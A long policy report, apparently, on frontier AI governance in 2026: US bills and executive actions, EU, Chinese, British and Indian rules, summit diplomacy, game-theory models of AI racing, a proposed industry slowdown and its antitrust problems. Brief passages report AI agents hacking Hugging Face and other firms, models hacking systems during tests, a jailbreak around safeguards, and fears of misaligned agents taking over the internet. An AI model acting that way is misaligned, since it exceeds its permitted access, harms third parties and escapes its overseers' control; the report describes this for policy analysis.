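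Independent testing would still require a lot of government work. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Department license the testers, check their independence from the AI industry and revoke a tester's licence if its methods became obsolete. The testers would judge whether a company had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh the risk that remained. The text defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. Two testers who agreed on that risk could still reach different verdicts if they valued the benefits differently.

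Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although its emergency powers would start almost immediately. Officials would probably need much of that time to write safety standards, recruit evaluators and place them inside companies. The July FRONTIER text gave Commerce 180 days to write its main rules through the normal process of publishing a proposal and considering public comments, and gave companies a year to publish their safety frameworks. The SAFE AI Act requires more of the government, so a longer wait is understandable, but Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast.

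Kornbluh suggests that laws include default rules that take effect if an agency misses its deadline. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it set dates after which companies could not bury certain untreated wastes, even if the agency had not finished its standards. This gave companies a reason to want the standards finished.

Any of these bills that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, leaving Congress a month to pass it.

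### In defence of slowness

James Madison complained in 1788 about the "facility and excess of law-making" in American governments, and defended the Senate partly as a check on it. The July FRONTIER text gives his argument some support. It allowed the regulator to raise the thresholds for computing power and company size but not to lower them, even if small firms became able to train dangerous models. It also repeatedly referred to lettered subsections in a numbered list of definitions. The numbering error is harmless, but a few months of scrutiny should catch both kinds of mistake.

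Deliberation can also protect against capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In October, Politico published a draft law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the law would require testing, public disclosure, independent evaluation and strong security. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could prevent stronger rules later. Whether or not the critics are right, they had time to read the draft because Congress was slow to act.

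A slow Congress doesn't prevent regulatory capture if officials and companies settle matters between themselves. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider regulation by the president less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Companies that can afford years of lobbying may also gain from a long debate.

People also disagree about whether the delay has improved the bills. Bullock's main objection to the June draft was preemption, which the bills no longer include. Londono wants one national rule and thinks this change made the bills worse.

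### How much does inertia explain?

Veto points delay a bill very little when almost nobody wants to use them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, for example, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them. Senators reintroduced it in January 2025, the Senate passed it without objection in February, and the House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2. Trump signed it in May. It is the only enacted law listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025).

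There has been no such agreement on regulating frontier models. In September neither party had united behind a plan, and Roll Call found no bill with enough support to pass. Johnson and Trump thought new restrictions were a mistake, while the Democrats had several rival plans. Inertia can explain why a policy with majority support takes years to become law, but not why licensing or a pause lacks a majority.

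When leaders don't allow a vote, though, it is hard to be sure that a bill lacks a majority. The 11 bills approved over the summer had majorities in committee. House members can force a vote if 218 of them sign a petition, but those in the Speaker's party would have to defy him. A national duty to publish safety frameworks is the most likely case of delay through inertia alone. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS saw signs of an emerging consensus on this duty, and two large states already impose it.

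The Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027 and will control the committees and the House schedule, but Trump keeps his veto. If he blocks a licensing bill that both chambers have passed, his veto will be the obvious reason there is no law. If the new House cannot pass such a bill, the reason will be disagreement among its members.

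## Why do governments choose different approaches?

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, but American officials restrict them through export controls and agreements with the companies. The European Union has a law that carries fines. China makes companies register chatbots before offering them to the public, and Britain tests models but has no power to block them. India relies mostly on existing laws.

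| | Binding | Voluntary | Who enforces | Main reasons given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States (federal) | Export controls and general law | Early access for officials; the September accord | Commerce Department for export controls; nobody for the accord | Leading China; national security |
| European Union | Safety, documentation and copyright duties | A code of practice that helps companies show compliance | The European Commission's AI Office | A single market; health, safety and rights |
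| China | Registration, content and labelling rules | A safety framework covering loss of control | Cyberspace Administration of China | National security, public order and development |
| United Kingdom | General law | Testing by a state institute | Existing regulators | Growth and security |
| India | General law; rules on deepfakes | National guidelines | IT ministry and existing regulators | Innovation and development |

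### The United States

In January 2025 Trump revoked a Biden administration order that had required developers to report very large training runs and share safety test results. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists later steps, including a July 2025 plan to remove "onerous regulations".

US policy changed in 2026, partly because of Mythos, a model that Anthropic called too dangerous to release publicly. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the change as a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. In one draft of the order, the government asked companies for 90 days of access to new models before release, according to *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (Defense One, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Trump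 cancelled a signing on 21 May because he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a version in which the government asks for up to 30 days.

Under that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", a group that officials help to select. The government would therefore see a model before almost anyone else outside the company. But because the test measures only hacking, the scheme would not cover a model that was bad at hacking but good at deceiving its developers.

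Under one clause, this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. The clause does not affect the government's other legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026). The ban covered some of Anthropic's own staff. The company had no practical way to separate foreign nationals from its other users, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

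The letter did not explain the danger. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right. The two sides had also clashed earlier in the year, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

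Lutnick lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that he reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke those commitments. Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, which is roughly what the June order had asked companies to do voluntarily.

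Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control agency, was open about the connection at a July congressional hearing covered by S&P Global (2026). When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the order. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. The American system is therefore less voluntary than its documents suggest. It is also less predictable than a licensing law, because a company cannot look up what would trigger the next letter. Anthropic complained about this unpredictability. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

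The accord of 29 September relied on promises again. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, besides the outside audits and board committees, the six companies that signed it agreed to have internal teams check their controls. The controls should also stop models from hacking other systems, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had already done during tests. Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

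Five days later, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after Trump's new official term for AI. It also includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026).

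The accord had no dates until the force met the six companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls should follow by 31 January, and the companies aim to hold their first board reviews by then too. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the deadline for hiring auditors by signing a contract on 31 December, and would face no stated penalty for missing it.

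### The European Union

The AI Act puts duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. They must adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. They must also keep technical documentation and give businesses that build on the model enough information to use it properly. Most open-source models are exempt from the last two duties.

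Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has such risk. That threshold is ten times the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. It doesn't need permission to release the model, so the Act is not a licensing law.

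The code of practice adds detail to the law. For example, a company that follows the code should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Signing is optional, but a company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it obeys the law. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025. In 2026 its chief executive signed the White House accord, which covers some of the same topics but is not enforced by fines.

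Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €30 billion, the maximum fine is €900 million. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market, which might cost a large developer more than the fine.

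OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first companies to face these powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December over agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office had been making inquiries since at least October, when lawyers were already disputing whether the Act reached that far.

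Both sides of that legal dispute can cite the Act. Its exemption for research and testing favours the companies, but does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act's duty to reduce systemic risk also includes risks from a model's development. OpenAI could answer that it never meant to test in the real world, since its agents were supposed to interact only with practice programs. If the companies win, the EU's strictest duties may not cover some of the accidents that worry people most, because those accidents can happen before a product exists.

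### China

China regulates the content AI models produce for the public more closely than what companies may build. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the political system. They also prohibit discrimination and require developers to respect intellectual property. Their stated aims include national security, the public interest and the healthy development of the technology.

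In China, a company whose public service could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before launch. By the end of 2024 the agency had registered 302 services. Under a technical standard from that year, the company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

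Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata. The authorities can order a company to correct or suspend its service, and can fine it under older data and cybersecurity laws.

The Interim Measures do not apply to research or to models that a company keeps from the public, so a Chinese laboratory could build a very capable model for its own use without registering it under these rules. A national safety framework published in September 2025 discusses loss of control, but nobody has to follow it. The State Council planned a general AI law in 2023 and 2024, then left it out of its 2025 plan.

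Internationally, China argues for shared rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI that always stays under human control and for every country to have an equal right to develop it, whatever its size or political system. The initiative also opposes "technological monopolies", which is almost certainly an objection to American export controls. In July 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai.

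### The United Kingdom and India

The British government has more technical expertise than legal power over AI. It set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when ministers told it to focus on threats such as cyberattacks and not on bias or freedom of speech. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models with the companies' agreement, but it can't block a release. Its staff helped test Fable's safeguards before the model launched in June 2026, and the American government still restricted the model days later.

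A 2023 policy paper from the British Conservative government left AI regulation to existing bodies, such as those for medicines and finance, because new laws might hold back innovation. Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, and won the election in July 2024. The new government repeated the promise in vaguer terms in that month's King's Speech, which set out its planned laws. Ministers then postponed the bill and had not published it by the end of 2025.

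On 1 March 2024, India's IT ministry told large platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable or under-tested models. Entrepreneurs objected, and two weeks later the ministry dropped the requirement. Its November 2025 guidelines recommend using existing law for now and include the principle of "innovation over restraint". India regulates deepfakes more strictly, with rules from February 2026 that require labels on realistic synthetic media and give platforms three hours to take down unlawful material after an official order.

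### Do legal traditions or home-grown companies explain the differences?

Many EU laws require manufacturers to show that a product meets safety standards before they sell it, and the AI Act takes much of its structure from rules for goods such as toys and lifts. American law relies more on lawsuits after something goes wrong. These legal traditions fit the general difference between the EU and US approaches to AI. Britain's preference for using existing regulators also has a long history.

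Legal tradition probably influences how a government writes a rule more than whether it writes one. The United States introduced reporting requirements under Biden and revoked them under Trump 15 months later, with no change in its legal tradition. California has binding rules for frontier developers, even though American common law is said to leave problems to lawsuits. Japan and South Korea both have civil-law systems that drew on German law, but Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties, while South Korea's, in force since January 2026, allows small fines, which the government said it would not impose for at least a year.

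A second explanation is that governments protect their own industries. The EU has few frontier developers, so its companies bear little of the cost of the strictest rules. The best evidence is from November 2023, when France and Germany, each with a promising AI start-up, joined Italy in opposing binding rules for the large models underlying other products. They had supported the AI Act in general but wanted codes of conduct in place of the rules most likely to affect those start-ups.

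Governments with leading AI developers don't always regulate them lightly. China has some of the world's best developers and makes them register, and California, where most of the American developers are, is also an exception. Britain and India have light rules without that reason for them, since neither owns a leading frontier company (Google DeepMind is based in London, but its owner is American) and neither has passed a frontier law. Plausibly, they hope to attract such companies. But if having an industry and wanting one both lead to light rules, the explanation can account for almost any country that regulates lightly, and it can't account for the EU, which has stricter rules even though it wants an AI industry too.

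### Do rivalry and domestic politics do better?

Trump cited rivalry with China as his reason for refusing to sign in May. Yet a few weeks later his administration imposed its toughest restriction of the year because it feared hostile actors would misuse the models. Rivalry can make a government reluctant to slow its companies and also eager to control who uses their products. It better explains why the June directive restricted only foreigners than why it was so strict. The stated danger was a jailbreak, which an American criminal could have used as easily as a foreign one.

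Rivalry between countries partly explains China's approach. A government worried about falling behind would exempt research from its rules, as China does, but it would not obviously require developers to test how their models answer questions about history. Rivalry does not explain the approach of the EU, which passed its law while the United States and China were competing over AI, or that of India, whose long rivalry with China has not led to controls on frontier models.

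Domestic politics best explains the timing of policy changes. In Washington, a new president reversed his predecessor's policy, and in 2026 officials argued for weeks about how far to go. NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access* describes them trying to balance preparing for AI's effects with keeping regulation light. Rugaber and colleagues report that the September accord came five weeks before the midterm elections, at a meeting meant to address public fears about AI. India's reversal followed complaints from its entrepreneurs. China's content rules serve a ruling party that believes it must control public debate to stay in power.

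Domestic politics doesn't explain Britain's approach well. The governing party changed in 2024, and the new one had campaigned on binding rules, yet the policy stayed much the same. Labour may have kept it because it wanted investment and good relations with Washington, but those motives belong to the industrial and security explanations. "Domestic politics" is also a very broad term. If it covers elections in America, lobbying in India and censorship in China, it will fit nearly every decision in hindsight but predict few in advance.

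No single explanation fits all five governments, and each explanation accounts for some parts of a policy better than others. This makes it hard to predict what evidence would bring their policies closer together. For example, proof that models can escape their developers' control might lead the EU to close its testing exemption and the White House to keep foreigners away from the models.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

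Governments have tried to narrow these differences at a series of summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration required little action from the signatories, who agreed to study the risks together and to keep meeting.

The meeting in Seoul in May 2024 produced more specific commitments. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to stop developing or releasing a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. More than two dozen governments, though not China's, agreed to work out which levels of risk would count as severe and to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris.

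At the Paris summit in February 2025, the French hosts widened the agenda to jobs, energy use and access to AI for poorer countries. About 60 countries signed the final declaration, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security. These objections were so different that no simple change of wording would have satisfied both governments. The summit did not produce agreed limits on severe risk either.

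In February 2026 India hosted the next meeting in New Delhi, which focused on development and wider access. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. That was roughly three times as many as at Bletchley, but the text was general and its projects were voluntary. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States could still endorse the declaration because it did not commit the country to anything he objected to.

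The governments at the Bletchley summit only had to agree that a danger existed. Later summits raised the questions of who should measure it, what limit was acceptable, and whether an international body should have any authority, and any answer would have disadvantaged someone. The participants also changed, and a country with no frontier AI company has more to gain from cheaper access to models and chips than from an agreement on when to stop training models.

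The United States and China have since made a narrower agreement between themselves. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they decided to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, which does not require either country to accept the other's rules or estimate of the danger. The following week, Trump made clear that he wanted little more. Rugaber and colleagues quote his reason: "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"

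## Why does competition make a slowdown hard to agree?

Trump saw no reason to do more while the United States was leading. Even a company or government that wants to slow down may refuse to because it expects its rivals to carry on. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when that expectation makes agreement impossible rather than just difficult.

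### A game for two developers

Suppose two AI developers must each decide whether to slow down or race. The table shows one developer's payoff, first if racing is harmless and then if racing by either one exposes both developers to an expected disaster loss of 2.

| Its choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if racing is harmless | Payoff with the disaster loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | Slow | 3 | 3 |
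| Race | Slow | 4 | 2 |
| Slow | Race | 1 | −1 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 0 |

If racing is harmless, each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down doesn't solve it, since each developer would gain by breaking the promise.

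With the disaster loss included, a developer does better by slowing if its rival slows (3 against 2), but still does better by racing if its rival races (0 against −1). Mutual slowing and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and the result depends on what each developer expects the other to do. If q is the chance that the rival slows, slowing has an expected value of 3q − (1 − q) and racing has an expected value of 2q, so slowing is better when q is above one half.

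More generally, if a developer puts the expected loss at d, it should slow when q is greater than 1 ÷ d. If d is 10, it needs just over 10% confidence in its rival, and if d is 1.25, it needs more than 80%. If d is below 1, it should race even if it trusts its rival completely. Disagreement about the size of the risk makes a slowdown harder to agree because the developer that expects the smallest loss needs the most confidence in its rival.

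Having more rivals also makes trust harder. If a company has four rivals and each has an independent 80% chance of slowing, the chance that all four slow is only 41%. If a single racer is enough to cause the loss, the company should race, given the same payoffs and a d of 2.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

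A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is ε × s × e ÷ µ. But the team already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely. This costs it ε ÷ n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

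s = µ ÷ (e × n),

or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more. More teams and more enmity therefore both reduce safety. A higher µ increases it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x ÷ (en − e + 1). If all the capabilities are public, the leading team chooses s = Δ ÷ e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. In both cases, s is capped at 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when µ is 1.

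| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Information adds to the danger because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes more risks to stay ahead. At low enmity, public information is safer than private information but more dangerous than no information. When skill matters more, public information can be more dangerous than private information. With two teams, a µ of 2 and an enmity of 1, making capabilities public raises the risk from 33% to 42%. Adding teams can reduce the danger if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

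The percentages come from a simplified model and are not forecasts. The model assumes that a single AI decides everything, that all teams dislike one another equally, and that only the winner's precautions matter. Its teams choose once and can't negotiate, inspect one another or punish cheating, and one team's safety research can't help the others.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, remove some of these limits. In their model, two profit-seeking companies can change speed at any time and respond to each other, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Whenever the leading company's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, only pacing is stable, even without a government to enforce it. In between, both outcomes are stable, and a company may race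 only because its rival does. In one example from this middle range, if the rival never slows, the leader gets 0.345 per unit of its initial profit by racing from the start and 0.340 by slowing until the rival catches up.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because companies give up less growth while they wait for it. In the simplest version of the model, the risk needed to make pacing stable falls by four-fifths if safety research speeds up from half to nine-tenths of the maximum pace of AI development.

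### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published that September, Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, though progress would still seem fast. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a large group of misaligned agents could behave. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

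1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step alone and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
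3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step borrows from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. It also addresses the trust problem in the two-player game, since a company can't rely on its rivals to slow down if it can't tell whether they have. The second step would reduce the number of independent competitors.

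Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have learned little about alignment from the models of that time, which couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception. He thinks current models are very useful for such research, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

This is a good reason to expect more from alignment research now, but a weaker reason to dismiss the earlier pause entirely. Governments could have used the time to recruit inspectors and write rules, even without a model that could deceive anyone. Someone who expects much stranger future systems could also use the bacteria comparison to argue against a slowdown today.

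### Who accepted what

Fudenberg and Koh note that over 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking Washington to back international work on the tools for pacing AI development. The table summarises the replies of the main companies and governments. The executives' views come mostly from Huamani. Trump's reply and part of China's come from Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026).

| | Accepted | Refused | Reason given |
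| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman, OpenAI | Pacing; evaluators inside the company | Stopping; waiting for an antitrust exemption | The safety gained is worth the cost, and competition doesn't justify recklessness |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction of the plan | Nothing outright, but he said the details needed work | The moment is critical |
| Musk, xAI | The slowdown | Relying on officials to judge models | Competitors understand the models and want to keep one another honest |
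| Nadella, Microsoft | Deliberate pacing; embedded evaluators | Control by a few companies | Other countries and fields, including academia, need a say |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | Each company's duty to train its models safely | A coordinated slowdown | Companies already face significant liability |
| Huang, Nvidia | Each company pacing itself until it is confident in a product | New laws and a general slowdown | Market forces are enough |
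| Trump | No part of the slowdown | Putting the American lead at risk | "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" |
| China's government | International cooperation | Chip controls; treating AI governance as a contest | The United States wants technological dominance |

Zuckerberg and Huang agree with Amodei that companies should be careful, but they want each company to judge for itself how to do that. This would work if a reckless company mainly hurt itself. In the two-player game, however, racing can harm both developers, and both may still race if they decide separately.

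Trump's slogan implies that second place is worth very little, which corresponds to an enmity close to 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' model. China's government objected for a different reason. In his essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. The commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei wanted China to cooperate eventually while he tried to slow the country down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

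The chip controls may improve safety, because a leader who is further ahead can take more precautions. Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it attributes partly to export controls. But the controls may also increase hostility. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula for public information, a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.6. If chip controls widened the lead to 0.4 but raised enmity to 0.8, the safety level would fall to 0.5. Nobody has measured either effect, so people who agree on the goal can reasonably disagree about the controls.

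### Competition law

American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly may well do so. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised this problem in June. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law on such agreements. They want triple damages and a court order against the slowdown.

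The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on the companies' public statements, as Stan explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). They do not say that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from the law. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day his policy chief said that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. A public promise to slow down may therefore reassure a company's rivals but also help to prove an illegal agreement.

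Some cooperation carries much less legal risk than an agreement to slow down. A promise not to train a larger model before June limits what two companies can sell, but warning each other about a way around their safeguards does not. Courts condemn some agreements automatically and judge others by their overall effect on competition, an approach called the rule of reason. An article in Lawfare proposes official guidance that good-faith safety research belongs under the rule of reason, or a law modelled on the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

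In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), antitrust experts considered an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that courts could weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' defence that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe work.

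Guidance would solve only part of the problem, because a letter from the Justice Department doesn't stop consumers from suing. Congress could protect the companies more fully by exempting them from antitrust law, which senators had tried to do earlier in the year (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The executive branch was hostile to an exemption. In September, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration later dismissed the request as digging a moat, meaning a barrier against competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

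A law that set the pace would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies can each obey a rule without making an agreement with one another. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred regulation, but on the grounds that the major developers had already shown they lack the incentive to keep AI free of risk. Companies that relied on such a law would have to wait for Congress to pass it.

### Checking a slowdown across borders

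Verification can make an agreement stable even between developers that see no danger in racing. Take the version of the two-player game where racing is harmless, and suppose inspectors have a probability k of catching a developer that cheats early enough for the other to resume racing without loss. A developer that cheats gets 2 if caught and 4 otherwise, or 4 − 2k on average, while one that keeps the agreement gets 3. Keeping the agreement is therefore better when k is above one half.

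The inspectors must also be quick. Companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not notice a breach for months. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer delay in detection makes cheating more attractive, because the cheater can build a larger lead before anyone responds. When the risk of disaster is moderate, pacing is stable only if the delay is below a limit.

Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay, but under an agreement between the United States and China, each government would have to let people the other trusts see training methods and computing resources that both countries want to keep secret. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests caution, because knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous. An evaluator who confirms that a company has kept to a limit, without revealing how its models work, would give competitors less useful information.

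Inspectors could count chips more easily than judge what researchers had discovered, but a limit on chips becomes less reliable each year as algorithms improve. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing promotes secrecy and makes it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research. A country that waits for trust before discussing inspection may therefore find inspection harder to arrange.

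### How much time could one country gain?

If American companies slowed down alone, the time they gained for safety work before a Chinese company caught up would equal their original lead, however much they slowed. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with a halted American industry in around six months. If the Americans instead continued at half speed while the Chinese company kept its full speed, it would catch up after 12 months. The Americans would have made six months' worth of progress by then, so they would have gained six months for safety work. If they continued at three-quarters speed, the Chinese company would catch up after 24 months, and the gain would still be six months.

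Amodei wants a year or two, so on this estimate he needs either China's cooperation or a wider lead. But the estimate assumes that the Chinese company's progress doesn't depend on American discoveries. If the company learns much of what it knows from American models, it would slow down too, and a unilateral slowdown would gain more time.

Open-weight models make a slowdown harder to agree. Their developers publish the models' internal settings, known as weights, so that anyone can download and modify them. The developer can't then recall millions of copies, as it could withdraw a model that ran only on its own computers. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that publishing weights is incompatible with inspections, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a model. He fears that Anthropic's plan would discourage American open-weight models when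 China already leads in them. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model family, three billion times in six months.

Downloads show that many developers use Qwen, but not that it is as capable or as dangerous as the best closed models. An agreement could exempt weaker open models and cover only models near the frontier. That exemption would become harder to defend as open models improved, and it would not stop a foreign company from releasing a frontier model openly.

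### What had happened by December

The first step of Amodei's plan had made the most progress. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work with access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people with desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. METR published its assessment three weeks later. Anthropic could redact parts of it, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing parts.

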